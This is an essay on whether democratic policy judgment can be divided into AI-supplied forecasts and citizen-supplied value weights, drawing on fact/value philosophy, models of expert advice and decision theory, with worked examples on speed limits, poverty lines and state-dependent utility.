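# Can Political Judgment Be Split into Facts for AI and Values for Citizens?

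## What the division of labour between AI and citizens proposes

The division of labour between AI and citizens is a proposal for how a democracy could use AI systems that predict the effects of policies better than people do. The AI supplies the predictions, and citizens, directly or through the people they elect, decide how much each outcome matters. The idea is older than AI. People often divide the work between scientists and citizens in the same way, as the Swiss research magazine Horizons does in *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement*. The philosopher Thomas Christiano worked out a version with human specialists in the AI's place, and the economist Robin Hanson worked out one with betting markets.

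A hypothetical town of 50,000 people is considering a lower speed limit. An AI predicts that over ten years the change would mean 5 fewer deaths and 1,000,000 more hours of travel, which is 20 hours per resident, or about 20 seconds a day. The break-even point is 200,000 hours of travel for each death averted. Residents should favour the lower limit if they think averting a death is worth more than that, and oppose it if they think it is worth less. Even a perfect forecast would not show which residents are right.

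A weight measures how much a given change in one outcome counts against a given change in another. Suppose one resident, Ann, values averting a death at 100,000 hours, and her neighbour Bob values it at 500,000. For Ann, the 5 deaths averted are worth 500,000 hours, less than the million hours the town would lose, so she votes to keep the old limit. For Bob, they are worth 2,500,000 hours, so he votes to lower it. Ann and Bob agree on every fact, but a different forecast could still end their dispute. If the AI predicted 12 fewer deaths for the same million hours, the break-even would drop to about 83,000 hours per death averted. That is below both their weights, so both would vote for the lower limit. Better prediction settles a political disagreement whenever everyone's weights fall on the same side of the break-even.

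Further facts about the hours of life lost do not supply the weight itself. Someone who dies on the road with 40 years left to live loses about 350,000 hours, which is more than 200,000. Favouring the lower limit on the basis of this sum treats an hour of slow driving as equal to an hour of life lost, which is already a weight. A resident could reasonably count an hour in the car as a small fraction of an hour lost to death.

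A factual claim is a claim about what is, was or will be the case, whatever anyone thinks of it, such as "The lower limit would avert 5 deaths." An evaluative claim is a claim that something is good, bad, just, or more important than something else. Many political sentences are mixed claims, which are empirical claims with at least one term defined by a value judgment. "Poverty fell" is mixed because someone has to decide what counts as poor. A facts-only adviser is an AI that answers factual questions about policies but doesn't judge which policy is best. It would give the town conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what would happen if the town adopted a given policy. The figure of 5 deaths is the difference between the forecasts with and without the lower limit.

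### The argument in five steps

The case for the division of labour has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A policy judgment consists of predictions and weights.
2. People can score predictions against events.
3. Such scores can show that AI predicts better than people.
4. No comparable public test exists for weights.
5. So citizens have reason to defer to AI on predictions, and no such reason to defer to it on weights.

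Premise 2 depends on resolvable questions, which are questions whose answers will become public by a stated date under agreed criteria, so that anyone can score the forecasts. An example is "How many people will die on the town's roads next year, by the police count?"

Such questions can help a layperson choose between two experts. The layperson can look at their past records, but Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, point out that judging a record usually takes the knowledge that the layperson lacks. Counting deaths doesn't require that knowledge. Scores are also useful because the people with the best credentials may not be the most accurate. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy*, describe how the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' economic and political predictions and found that the average expert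 did about as well as random guessing. In a follow-up project with thousands of participants, some people were extraordinarily accurate, and they were not necessarily experts on the subjects they made predictions about. If credentials are this poor a guide, a town has good reason to ask any forecaster, human or machine, for scores.

Premise 4 is only that the whole town will never be able to look up whether 200,000 hours was too much to give up. There could still be a right answer about what averting a death is worth, and some people could still be wiser about it than others.

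Christensen and colleagues give a real example from the coronavirus pandemic. Epidemiologists knew more than most people about how a virus spreads and how to contain it, but they had no special knowledge of how to weigh economic costs and restrictions on civil liberties against disease and death. In many countries, medical experts still slipped into judging whether closing schools was a good thing, and critics accused them of posing as politicians.

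### Which objection attacks which premise

Premise 1 attracts the most criticism. In *Cartography of pathways*, a paper on how scientists should assess environmental policy, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) argue that facts and values are always entangled in research. Part of their evidence is that the words "efficiency", "vulnerability", "risk" and "development" all describe and evaluate at once. They argue against the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether a factual claim is supported. Another argument against that ideal appeals to inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim when the two errors have different consequences. The town wastes travel time if it wrongly believes that the lower limit saves lives, but people die if it wrongly rejects that claim. The amount of evidence needed may therefore depend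 on how bad each mistake would be.

Holst and Molander answer that facts and values are entangled in practice but remain logically distinct. Knowing whether a policy has an effect does not tell us whether that effect is welcome, or vice versa. They add that the distinction holds even if its boundary is blurry. This seems right, but the division of labour also requires someone to separate facts from values in actual advice. Christensen and colleagues mention two Norwegian expert reports on taxation that recommended significantly different tax schemes, and they find it difficult to establish on exactly what grounds. A reader who cannot tell whether two reports differ over effects or over aims cannot defer to the experts on effects alone.

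There is also an objection to Premise 1 based on rights. When crowds demonstrated during the pandemic, epidemiologists saw events that could spread the virus, while legal experts stressed the demonstrators' rights to free expression and association. If a right limits what a government may do, it is not one more quantity to trade against infections. A defender of the argument can keep the premise by stretching "weights" to cover such limits, but citizens then have a harder job than choosing numbers.

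Critics of premise 2 can say that many political predictions are too vague or too distant to score. Even in the town example, only one of the two forecasts can ever be tested, because the town will either lower the limit or keep it. Premise 3 is empirical, and the published results of AI forecasters support it only for the kinds of question used in the tests.

Premise 3 also faces the familiar worries about experts, who make errors, have biases, and sometimes serve an interest other than the truth. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) compares language models with human experts as advisers to democratic assemblies and thinks the models have an advantage here. They have no career to advance and no industry paying them, although their training leaves them with biases and implicit value judgments. Scoring gives some protection, since an error lowers the score whatever caused it, but only on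 questions that eventually resolve.

One objection to Premise 4 is that moral expertise exists. Christensen and colleagues think that some people inquire into questions of value better than others and argue more convincingly about conflicts between norms. They cite a Norwegian commission on health care priorities that worked through theories of justice at a level most laypeople would struggle to follow. They also observe that the lawyers, economists and engineers who usually advise governments have little training in such questions. This gives reason to think that some people reason better about values, but it doesn't give sceptical residents a way to confirm who those people are. Residents who doubt that a philosopher has given the right weight to a death averted can only read the philosopher's arguments, and credible philosophers disagree.

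Some critics could accept all four premises and still reject step 5, because advice contains more than predictions. Špecián calls an "accuracy only" notion of advice misguided. An adviser has to combine information, prioritize some views over others and frame the result for a lay audience, and values enter at each point. In the town, an AI that reports only deaths and hours leaves out injuries and noise, and its accuracy score would not show the omission.

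People who have a reason to defer may still not do so. Horizons describes research across European democracies in which citizens valued experts' independence and credentials but disapproved of their involvement in policy when it did not fit the citizens' own interests and values. If the same holds for AI, the residents who dislike the lower limit may well reject the forecast too, even if the forecaster has a good record.

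### Knowing better and having authority

The political philosopher David Estlund coined the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the step from "I know best" to "I should rule". In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what should be done, but he denies that this gives them authority over anyone. As he put it in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *On Bosses* (2006), his next essay in the exchange, he agreed that a majority also bosses people and that there can be legitimate bosses. But he finds no principle tying expertise to authority that all reasonable citizens could accept, given that they will disagree about who the experts are. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of his view, sets out the argument he opposes: political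 questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, those who know should rule, and so the elite should rule. Estlund attacks the third premise, while many democrats deny the first or second.

The division of labour appeals to people who share his doubt because it uses the AI's competence but leaves authority with citizens. The AI has no vote or veto. The town could accept every figure in the forecast and still keep the old limit without making a factual mistake.

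Other ways of using competence give more power to those who have it. The philosopher Jason Brennan would give the vote only to citizens who pass a competence test, and he considers rule by the well-informed less unjust than universal suffrage, as the blog Bet On It reports in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. John Stuart Mill suggested extra votes for the educated. Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates. Someone who agrees with Brennan that voters know too little, and with Estlund that this gives nobody else a right to rule, can reject all three arrangements and still accept an adviser that only supplies facts.

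Public scores may also give citizens with different outlooks a shared reason to believe the same forecaster. *Authority and Expertise*, a paper on when citizens have reason to obey experts, argues that in a society with many outlooks, citizens usually have either no such reason or reason to obey different experts, so no expert gains general authority. But a forecaster's record on resolvable questions is the same for everyone, so Ann and Bob could both have reason to believe the same AI about road deaths, even if they agree on little else. That reason extends only to the forecast, as the proposal requires, because it leaves value judgments to citizens.

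However, an AI can influence a decision without having formal authority over it. Christensen and colleagues note that politicians who lack clear ideas about a problem easily go along with what experts propose. Nothing in the five steps prevents a town council from doing the same with an AI.

### Habermas's three models of expert and politician

In a 1963 essay, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas sorted the possible relations between science and politics into three models. *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager 2007) gives a short account of them, and *Struktur- und Rollenmodelle der wissenschaftlichen Politikberatung* (Kowarsch 2010), a German working paper on scientific advice to governments, gives a longer one.

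In the technocratic model, scientists set the aims as well as the means because problems have become so complex, and politicians carry out what the scientists decide. Kowarsch gives the example of the British government asking scientists in 2005 to find out how much warming counts as dangerous. In the town, an AI would announce the right speed limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas objected that technocracy turns questions about how people want to live into technical problems for experts and so removes the need for public discussion of values. Kowarsch adds that the model presupposes a scientific consensus and gives no guidance when there is none.

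The decisionist model goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, and the philosopher Karl Popper also favoured it. Politicians set the aims, and scientists work out suitable means without making value judgments. The European Union's target of limiting warming to 2°C, adopted in 1996, fits the model because politicians chose the number and research projects then studied what it would cost and which policies could reach it. Weber feared that without this division, experts would present politicians with ready-made solutions as if no choice remained. Kowarsch remarks that politicians often welcome such solutions because they can then blame science for unpopular decisions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, Habermas objected that decisionism treats people's values as brute facts. On this view, leaders can choose between values or add them up, but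 nobody expects argument to change them.

In the pragmatist model, scientists, politicians and the public stay in discussion throughout, and the aims can change. Edenhofer and Kowarsch imagine a government that wants to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, where the cheapest route relies heavily on bioenergy. Growing the crops then turns out to raise emissions through changes in land use, and to threaten to raise food prices. Food security becomes one of the aims, the weight given to each aim shifts, and the government may even have to revise the 2°C goal. They argue that aims and means depend on each other, so nobody can evaluate them separately.

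There is a little evidence on how such arrangements perform. Sager surveyed the Swiss cantons about their policies for preventing alcohol abuse and found that the best overall results came where administrators dominated and kept close ties to scientists. The study covered only one policy field in one country, and it measured policy design and the services delivered, so it doesn't show whose values the policies served.

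The division of labour is closest to the decisionist model, which also gives values and facts to different parties. In the decisionist model, scientists recommend a means to a given aim, but calling something "the best way to prevent five deaths" already involves a judgment about which side effects are acceptable. A facts-only adviser instead reports the consequences of each option and leaves citizens to choose the means as well as the aim. Citizens also don't have to decide in advance how much each value matters to them. They can change their minds after seeing a forecast and ask for another.

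This lets the proposal handle much of the bioenergy case. A forecast that covered food prices would give citizens a chance to add food security to their aims. But someone has to think to ask about food prices. Edenhofer and Kowarsch want researchers to talk with the public because researchers alone can hardly know every aim that matters. An AI that answers only the questions people ask has the reverse problem, because residents who ask only about deaths and hours won't learn about noise.

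Habermas's complaint about brute values applies to only some versions of the proposal. Premise 4 is that weights have no public test, but argument could still change them. A town would be treating its residents' values as fixed if it polled them for a number and fed the average into a formula, but not if they met to argue about how much averting a death is worth, with the forecast in front of them.

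## What makes a claim factual, evaluative or both

In the best-known statement of the difference, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that no "ought" follows from "is" alone. Even if the AI's forecast for the lower speed limit is right, it doesn't follow that the town ought to lower the limit. That conclusion needs another premise that already contains an "ought", such as "The town ought to adopt any measure that averts a death for 200,000 hours or less".

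Hume's wider argument, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1738), is that moral views move people to act and reason alone never does. People can use reason only to learn that something they would want exists, or how to get it. He imagines wrongly thinking a distant fruit delicious, then choosing the wrong way to reach it. Those are the only two mistakes of reasoning he could make about the fruit, and nobody would call him wicked for either. A facts-only adviser would correct both kinds of mistake. It could tell residents what life under the lower limit would be like, and whether the limit would reduce deaths at all.

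Hume's rule is only that value judgments don't follow logically from facts alone. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has pointed out that scientific theories don't follow logically from observations, but observations still support them. Facts may support a value judgment in the same way. For example, Ann might reasonably give more weight to a death after reading what a fatal crash does to a family.

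Max Weber, the sociologist behind the decisionist model, turned the distinction between factual and evaluative claims into a rule for researchers. When he became editor of a journal of social science and social policy, he worried that its contributors' pro-labour leanings would blind readers to uncomfortable facts. As Thacher recounts in *Perils of Value Neutrality* (2014), Weber still allowed ideals in the journal, but he asked contributors to make clear where they were analysing facts and where they were appealing to sentiment.

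Under Weber's rule, researchers can study values as facts about people. "Most residents think the present limit is too high" is a factual claim that a survey can test, although the opinion it reports is evaluative. Weber treated political legitimacy this way, asking whether people accept a government's authority and setting aside whether they should.

### Four distinctions that people confuse with it

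A claim about subjective experience can be factual. "Half the town's cyclists feel frightened on the main road" is true or false depending on how many of them feel frightened, whatever anyone thinks of the claim.

"It is bad when a car kills a child" is an evaluative claim, even though everybody in the town accepts it. Because they agree, nobody has to argue for it, so a speaker can leave it out and seem to be drawing a conclusion from the facts alone.

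**Means and ends.** A claim about a means can be evaluative, such as "Cameras that photograph every driver would be an unacceptable intrusion", and a claim about an end can be factual, such as "Most residents want fewer road deaths". According to Carleton University's summary of the book *Facts, values, and the policy world*, many goods, such as freedom and happiness, are both means and ends. An analyst who assumes people work only for pay, for example, may recommend a policy that damages something else they value in their jobs.

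Whether a claim can be checked is a separate question from whether it is factual or evaluative. "An odd number of people crossed the site of the town in the year 1000" is a factual claim that nobody will ever be able to check. Calling a bridge bad is an evaluative claim, but anyone can confirm it if the bridge collapsed on its opening day, because everyone shares the standard. The division of labour between AI and citizens depends on the distinction between checkable and uncheckable claims more than on the other three, since the reason to defer to the AI is its record on predictions that people have checked.

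### Putnam's distinction without a dichotomy

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), accepts a distinction between facts and values but denies that it is a dichotomy. An ordinary distinction is useful in some cases and doesn't clearly apply in others. For example, people can tell claims about chemistry from other claims without drawing any deep conclusion about the others. Believers in a fact/value dichotomy think that every meaningful claim must be either factual or evaluative, and that a great deal follows from which it is. They concluded that value judgments are beyond rational argument.

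Part of Putnam's case is about the word "fact". For Hume, a matter of fact was roughly something people could sense. The logical positivists, a group of early twentieth-century philosophers who wanted to rid knowledge of untestable statements, started from a similar idea. By that definition there are no facts about right and wrong, because nobody can see or touch wrongness, but there are no facts about electrons either, for the same reason. By the late 1930s Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, accepted words like "electron" as long as the whole theory helped to predict experience. Putnam concludes that the positivists had given up the narrow idea of fact on which their dichotomy between facts and values depended.

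He also argues that scientists rely on values when they choose simple and coherent theories over others. These values are not moral, but nobody can show that simplicity and coherence lead to the truth without relying on them. This is a good argument against the view that science involves no values at all. It does little to undermine the town's forecast, since Ann and Bob can agree on how to count deaths even if they disagree about what a death is worth.

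Putnam's main evidence is a class of concepts that philosophers call thick, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "right". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, applying a thick concept seems to involve both evaluation and description. Putnam's example is "cruel". A parent who calls a teacher very cruel has criticised him, and can't simply add that he is a very good teacher. But a historian can also write that a ruler's cruelties provoked several rebellions, using the word to explain what happened.

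Defenders of the fact/value dichotomy try to split words like "cruel" into a description and a condemnation. The British philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that "cruel" describes an action as causing deep suffering and adds that it is wrong. Putnam replies that this description picks out the wrong actions. Surgeons caused great pain before anaesthesia, but they weren't normally being cruel. Someone who leads a gifted young person into debauchery to ruin their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam thinks we can't say which actions are cruel without using "cruel" or a synonym, and that people can't use the word well unless they can at least imagine the point of view from which cruelty is bad.

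"Corrupt" is a thick concept that comes up often in politics. An official who sells building permits is corrupt. A harder case is a mayor who accepts a legal campaign donation from a builder and later approves the builder's plans. Two residents may agree on every payment and date but still disagree about whether the mayor is corrupt, because they disagree about what a mayor owes the public.

In *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, Elijah Millgram does not accept this argument, though he thinks the fact-value distinction fails for other reasons. He finds it too good to be true that such a controversial conclusion should follow from the uncontroversial premise that people use thick concepts.

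For the division of labour, whether an adviser can do without the word "corrupt" matters more than whether the word can be split into fact and value. A facts-only adviser could report the mayor's donations, meetings and approvals without using the word, which would give residents everything they could check. But if they asked whether the mayor was corrupt, the adviser would have to decline to answer, and that may be what they most want to know.

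### Alexandrova's mixed claims

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, looks at whole scientific claims instead of single words. She calls a hypothesis mixed if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (Prudential values concern what is good for a person.)

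She says that the definition need not be limited to hypotheses, since measures and theories can be mixed too. A simple report such as "Poverty fell" therefore also counts as mixed.

One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Before psychologists can test this, they have to decide what well-being is. Some measure the balance of positive over negative emotions, some ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and some look for signs of flourishing, such as competence and a sense of meaning. The choice can change the result. A 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton is titled "High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being". On those findings, whether higher incomes make people better off depends on which of the two counts as well-being.

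Choosing a measure of well-being involves a value judgment. Researchers sometimes make that judgment openly, by arguing that one measure captures well-being better than another. They can also make it without noticing, by adopting their field's usual measure. An AI that repeats official statistics would make it in this second way.

Mixed claims are a separate problem from inductive risk, as Alexandrova explains in *Value-Added Science*, a post for the LSE. In a mixed claim, the value judgment is in the definition, so it would remain even if the evidence were perfect.

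### Four political sentences

**"Unemployment is 5%."** Suppose a town has 19,000 people with jobs and 1,000 without jobs who looked for one in the past month. The unemployment rate is 1,000 out of 20,000, or 5%. If we also count 500 people who want a job but have given up looking, the rate is 1,500 out of 20,500, or 7.3%. Alexandrova treats unemployment as a partly normative concept because someone has to judge what it takes to be out of work involuntarily, so the claim is both factual and evaluative. But "unemployment" is much less thick than "cruel", because a clerk with a list of rules can count the unemployed without any view about whether unemployment is bad.

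**"Poverty fell"** is a mixed claim with more evaluative content than the one about unemployment, because calling people poor usually implies that they lack something they ought to have. Once someone has set a poverty line, a clerk could still count the people below it without deciding what anyone ought to have.

**"The drug is safe."** Almost every drug harms some of the people who take it, so "safe" means that the harm is acceptable. Suppose a drug causes serious heart trouble in 1 patient in 10,000. Doctors might call it safe if it treats cancer and unsafe if it treats hay fever. A facts-only adviser could report the risk and the benefits, but it could call the drug safe only after someone else had set the acceptable level of risk.

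**"The school is failing."** This is the hardest of the four claims to separate into fact and value. Suppose only 38% of pupils pass their final exams, but they arrive two years behind the national average and leave one year behind. The school is failing if its job is to get pupils through exams, but doing well if its job is to help them catch up. Parents may care about something else, such as whether their children are happy there. The American sociologist Philip Selznick, whose work Thacher defends, similarly argued that what counts as a method of education depends on what people take education to be. "Failing" is also a thick term, because calling a school failing implies that something is wrong with it.

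### Agreeing on a definition first

Someone who wants to keep facts and values separate can reply that all four sentences become purely factual once people agree on definitions. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave a classic version of this reply, which distinguishes endorsing a standard from judging whether something meets it. A scientist can find that an animal fits the definition of "anaemic" without judging anaemia to be bad. John Stuart Mill had earlier held that a scientist's job is to show what follows from what, and that science alone can't qualify anyone to decide which ends to pursue.

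Alexandrova puts Nagel's proposal in the form of a conditional: "If T is operationalized as O, then C." T is the value-laden term, O is a way of measuring it, and C is the finding. Poverty shows how this works. Imagine five households whose incomes, corrected for inflation, change as follows over ten years:

| Household | Income in year 1 | Income in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 13,000 |
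| B | 14,000 | 16,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| D | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| E | 50,000 | 80,000 |

An absolute poverty line stays at the same purchasing power. If the line is 12,000, household A is poor in year 1 and nobody is poor in year 10, so poverty falls from 20% to zero.

A relative poverty line moves with other people's incomes. Suppose it is 60% of the median, the income of the middle household. In year 1 the median is 20,000 and the line is 12,000, so only A is poor. In year 10 the median is 30,000 and the line is 18,000, so A and B are both poor. The poverty rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, although every household's income has risen.

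Both results are correct. Poverty fell if being poor means having less than 12,000, and it rose if being poor means having less than 60% of the median. People who think poverty is a lack of basic necessities have reason to prefer the absolute line, while those who think it is being unable to live as others around them do have reason to prefer the relative one. Both groups can accept the same figures, and an AI could forecast both rates under any policy they were considering. They could later check its forecasts for the policy they adopted against the actual figures.

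The reply therefore works for poverty, and it would work for unemployment too, but somebody must choose the definition. That means choosing the level of the poverty line as well as whether it is absolute or relative. With a relative line at 40% of the median instead of 60%, none of the five households is poor in either year.

### Who chooses the definition

Alexandrova considers three ways in which a follower of Nagel could make the choice, and rejects them all.

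Scientists could use the community's own definition, but members of a community disagree, and any way of settling their disagreement is itself a value judgment. This method can also replace the question scientists meant to study with one about what people believe. Thacher's example is the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people cooperate more with authorities whose procedures they consider fair, and who lets the people he surveys decide what is fair. Thacher objects that employees might be fooled by an illusion of fairness, so managers may only learn from the finding how to get compliance. A survey of what residents call poverty would likewise measure the residents' opinions, and they could be wrong about who is badly off.

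Even if scientists reported results under many definitions instead of one, somebody would have to decide which were plausible enough to include, because there is no end to the possible definitions. For well-being, Alexandrova mentions knowledge of God and meditative states, which psychologists rarely measure.

The last option is to leave definitions to philosophers or democratic decision-makers and measurement to scientists, which is very close to the division of labour. Alexandrova objects that value judgments arise throughout the research, so the scientist would have to consult them repeatedly. In the poverty example, somebody must also decide whether free school meals count as income and whether a family of five needs more than a single person. She adds that scientists learn about values from their work. Developmental psychologists came to think that attachment is crucial to a child's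 well-being because they knew what growing up in institutions does to orphans.

Her point about scientists' knowledge seems weaker than her point about repeated choices. Psychologists can tell citizens what happens to orphans and let them draw their own conclusions about what children need, and so could an AI. But citizens can't vote on every choice that goes into a measurement.

Alexandrova reduces this difficulty by telling scientists to check whether a finding holds under all the disputed definitions. If household A's income had risen from 10,000 to 13,000 and no other income had changed, poverty would have fallen to zero under both the 12,000 line and the 60% line. People would not have had to agree on a line to accept that finding. An adviser could likewise ask citizens to choose a definition only when their choice would change the answer.

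Where it does, she wants the people affected to take part in the decision. Her example is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which consulted the public between 2010 and 2012 about how to measure national well-being. The office then included life satisfaction and happiness alongside measures such as life expectancy and educational achievement.

People also easily forget that using a particular method or definition is a choice. A UK Treasury economist once told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Alexandrova uses the story to illustrate how experts can slip contested values into their findings through inattention. A facts-only adviser that announced "Poverty fell" without defining poverty would do the same.

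An adviser that always states its definitions may still lose something. Selznick complained that social scientists had replaced friendship with measures of who chooses whom, which reveal little about the quality of a relationship. In the 3:16 interview *On the Science of Wellbeing*, Alexandrova calls it hopeless to require neutral concepts in the social, environmental and medical sciences. Her claim is too strong for the unemployment rate. It is much more plausible for "The school is failing", because a pass rate is easy to check but may have little to do with what worries the parents.

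### Why moral realism doesn't settle the matter

Moral realism is the view that some evaluative claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, "Averting a death is worth more than 200,000 hours of travel" might be one of these claims. It would then be factual as well as evaluative, and it might seem that the AI should judge it.

The argument for the division of labour allows for right answers about values. It requires only that outsiders can check an AI's answers about facts better than its answers about values. An AI might know what averting a death is worth, but Ann and Bob would have no scores to show that it did. They would also have no such scores if moral realism were false.

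Putnam would deny that this puts values beyond reason. He thinks people can know some things about ethics, such as that it is better to care about others regardless of their nationality or religion. He also thinks there is always room for further argument. The division of labour is compatible with this, since Bob may persuade Ann that the weight she assigns is too low, but she has to judge his arguments for herself.

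Philosophers influenced by John Dewey go further and say that communities can test values by living according to them. The town could lower the speed limit for five years and see how residents liked it. This might teach them a lot, but some would remember the quiet streets and others the slow journeys, and they would still have to decide which mattered more.

Limiting the AI to claims that people can check also excludes some factual claims. The town can never test both of its forecasts, so people can come to trust the AI's estimate of deaths averted only indirectly, through its record on forecasts they were able to check.

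## Separating probabilities from utilities

Decision theorists write the split between predictions and values as a formula. If a policy a could lead to several outcomes, and s stands for any one of them, the policy's expected utility is

EU(a) = Σ p(s|a)·u(s)

The probability p(s|a) is how likely outcome s would be if the town adopted policy a. The utility u(s) is a number for how good or bad a given person thinks that outcome would be. We multiply the two numbers for each outcome, and the sign Σ means that we add up the results. People who follow the theory choose the policy with the highest total.

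Under the division of labour, the AI supplies every p and citizens supply every u, whatever method the town uses to collect them. In the speed limit example, suppose the AI gives a 50% chance that the lower limit would avert 8 deaths and a 50% chance that it would avert 2, with a million hours of extra travel either way. At Bob's weight of 500,000 hours per death, the two outcomes are worth 3,000,000 hours and 0 hours after subtracting the extra travel. His expected utility, measured in hours, is 0.5 × 3,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 1,500,000. At Ann's weight of 100,000 hours, the utilities are −200,000 and −800,000, and her expected utility is −500,000. Keeping the old limit counts as zero for both of them, so Bob votes for the lower limit and Ann votes against it, as they did on the forecast of 5 deaths averted.

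The formula has separate terms for probability (p) and utility (u). But using it requires somebody to find out each citizen's utilities without mixing in that citizen's beliefs, and then to combine the utilities of citizens whose beliefs differ.

### What one person's choices reveal

Theorists who follow the American statistician Leonard Savage try to infer people's beliefs from how they bet. Someone who would rather win £100 if it rains than £100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. But this inference assumes that £100 is worth the same to her in either weather. When the value of a prize depends on what else happens, theorists say that utility is state-dependent.

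Clara works at the town's factory and thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it will close next year. If it closes she will lose her job, and an extra pound would then be worth twice as much to her as it would be if the factory stayed open. Her utilities for an extra pound are therefore 2 and 1. Suppose someone offers her a small bet that pays x pounds if the factory closes and costs her y pounds if it doesn't. Its expected utility is

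1/2 × 2 × x − 1/2 × 1 × y = x − y/2

so she accepts whenever y is less than 2x. Her neighbour Dora thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the factory will close, and a pound is worth 1 to her either way. For Dora the same bet has an expected utility of

2/3 × x − 1/3 × y

which is also positive whenever y is less than 2x. Clara and Dora would accept and refuse exactly the same bets, although they disagree about the factory.

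Their choices reveal only the products of probability and utility, and for both women the product is twice as large for closure as for survival. Baccelli shows in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the same problem arises with other numbers. If we replace a person's probabilities p with any other probabilities q that give every state some chance, and multiply the utility in each state s by p(s)/q(s), every product stays the same. Infinitely many pairs of beliefs and utilities therefore fit everything a person would ever choose. Savage called this difficulty serious in a letter quoted in Tsakas (2025), *Belief identification by proxy*, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

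Savage could accept this because Clara's choices are the same under either description, as long as she acts on her own beliefs. The division of labour replaces her beliefs with the AI's forecast. Suppose the AI puts the chance of closure at 0.4, and the town is considering a fund that would pay each worker £10 if the factory closes and charge each worker £10 if it stays open. A pound is really worth twice as much to Clara if the factory closes, so the fund is worth 0.4 × 2 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 × 10 = +2 to her. Even with a good forecast and a complete record of her choices, an official who assumed that a pound is always worth the same to her would get 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 and wrongly advise her against the fund.

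Betting markets have the same weakness. If most traders were in Clara's position, a ticket paying £1 on closure would sell for about 67 pence, even though they all thought the chance of closure was 1/2.

### What asking people repairs

The obvious remedy is to ask Clara how likely she thinks the factory is to close. Once she says 1/2, the town can infer from her bets that a pound is worth twice as much to her if it closes. The town could also ask about her utilities directly: "If you had lost your job, how much more would £10 matter to you?" She answers as if the factory had closed, so how likely she thinks that is shouldn't affect her answer.

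A town has no reason to exclude such reports. Many economists do so because they want to infer beliefs from behaviour alone, but Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, concludes that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices.

But nothing checks Clara's answers. She might not know how much she would need the money, or she might exaggerate to get a bigger fund. Paying her for accurate predictions doesn't help, because a payment for being right about the factory is another bet on the factory. Wishful thinking makes things worse. Tsakas cites studies in which people overestimated the chances of political events they wanted, and bets alone can't separate that bias from state-dependent utility.

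Asking people for their utilities also leaves some of their beliefs in the answers. "The factory closes" is short for everything that would follow, and when Clara says how bad that would be, she is guessing how long she would be out of work and whether her friends would leave town. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Mongin endorses a general form of this point, that the consequences in a decision model are never really final because each leads to further uncertain consequences. The AI could forecast those too, and the town could ask Clara about more detailed outcomes. But the town would have to stop somewhere, and from there on it would rely on her beliefs about what comes next.

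Tsakas has a method for inferring beliefs from bets after all. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal how likely she thinks it is. But if he enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo, she has no reason to care which one he got once his health is settled. So bets about the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't, will reveal her real beliefs.

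Suppose her bets imply a 3/4 chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 1/3 chance that he got it if he doesn't. If r is her probability that he recovers, then 3/4 × r + 1/3 × (1 − r) must equal 1/2, the overall chance that he got the drug, so r is 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, her probability that he recovers on the placebo is 0.2, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. The calculation fails if she thinks the drug makes no difference, and her bets give misleading probabilities if she cares about the drug for its own sake, for example because of side effects. The method still assumes something about what she cares about, but this is much more plausible than assuming that money is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers.

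Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* proves that choices often identify both beliefs and utilities when people depart from expected utility, which is little help to someone who wants to keep the expected utility formula.

### Anna and Ben

Even if every resident reported their utilities truthfully, the town would still have to combine them. Suppose the council is considering closing the high street to cars for a trial year. The trial works if the shops take more money, in which case the closure becomes permanent. Otherwise, the council will drop the idea for good. Anna wants a car-free street and Ben wants to keep driving there. Having no trial has a utility of zero for both.

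| | Chance that the trial works | Utility if it works | Utility if it fails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | +1 | −4 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = +0.5 |
| Ben | 0.1 | −4 | +1 | 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.5 |

Both support the trial. Anna expects it to succeed, and Ben expects it to fail and finish off the idea.

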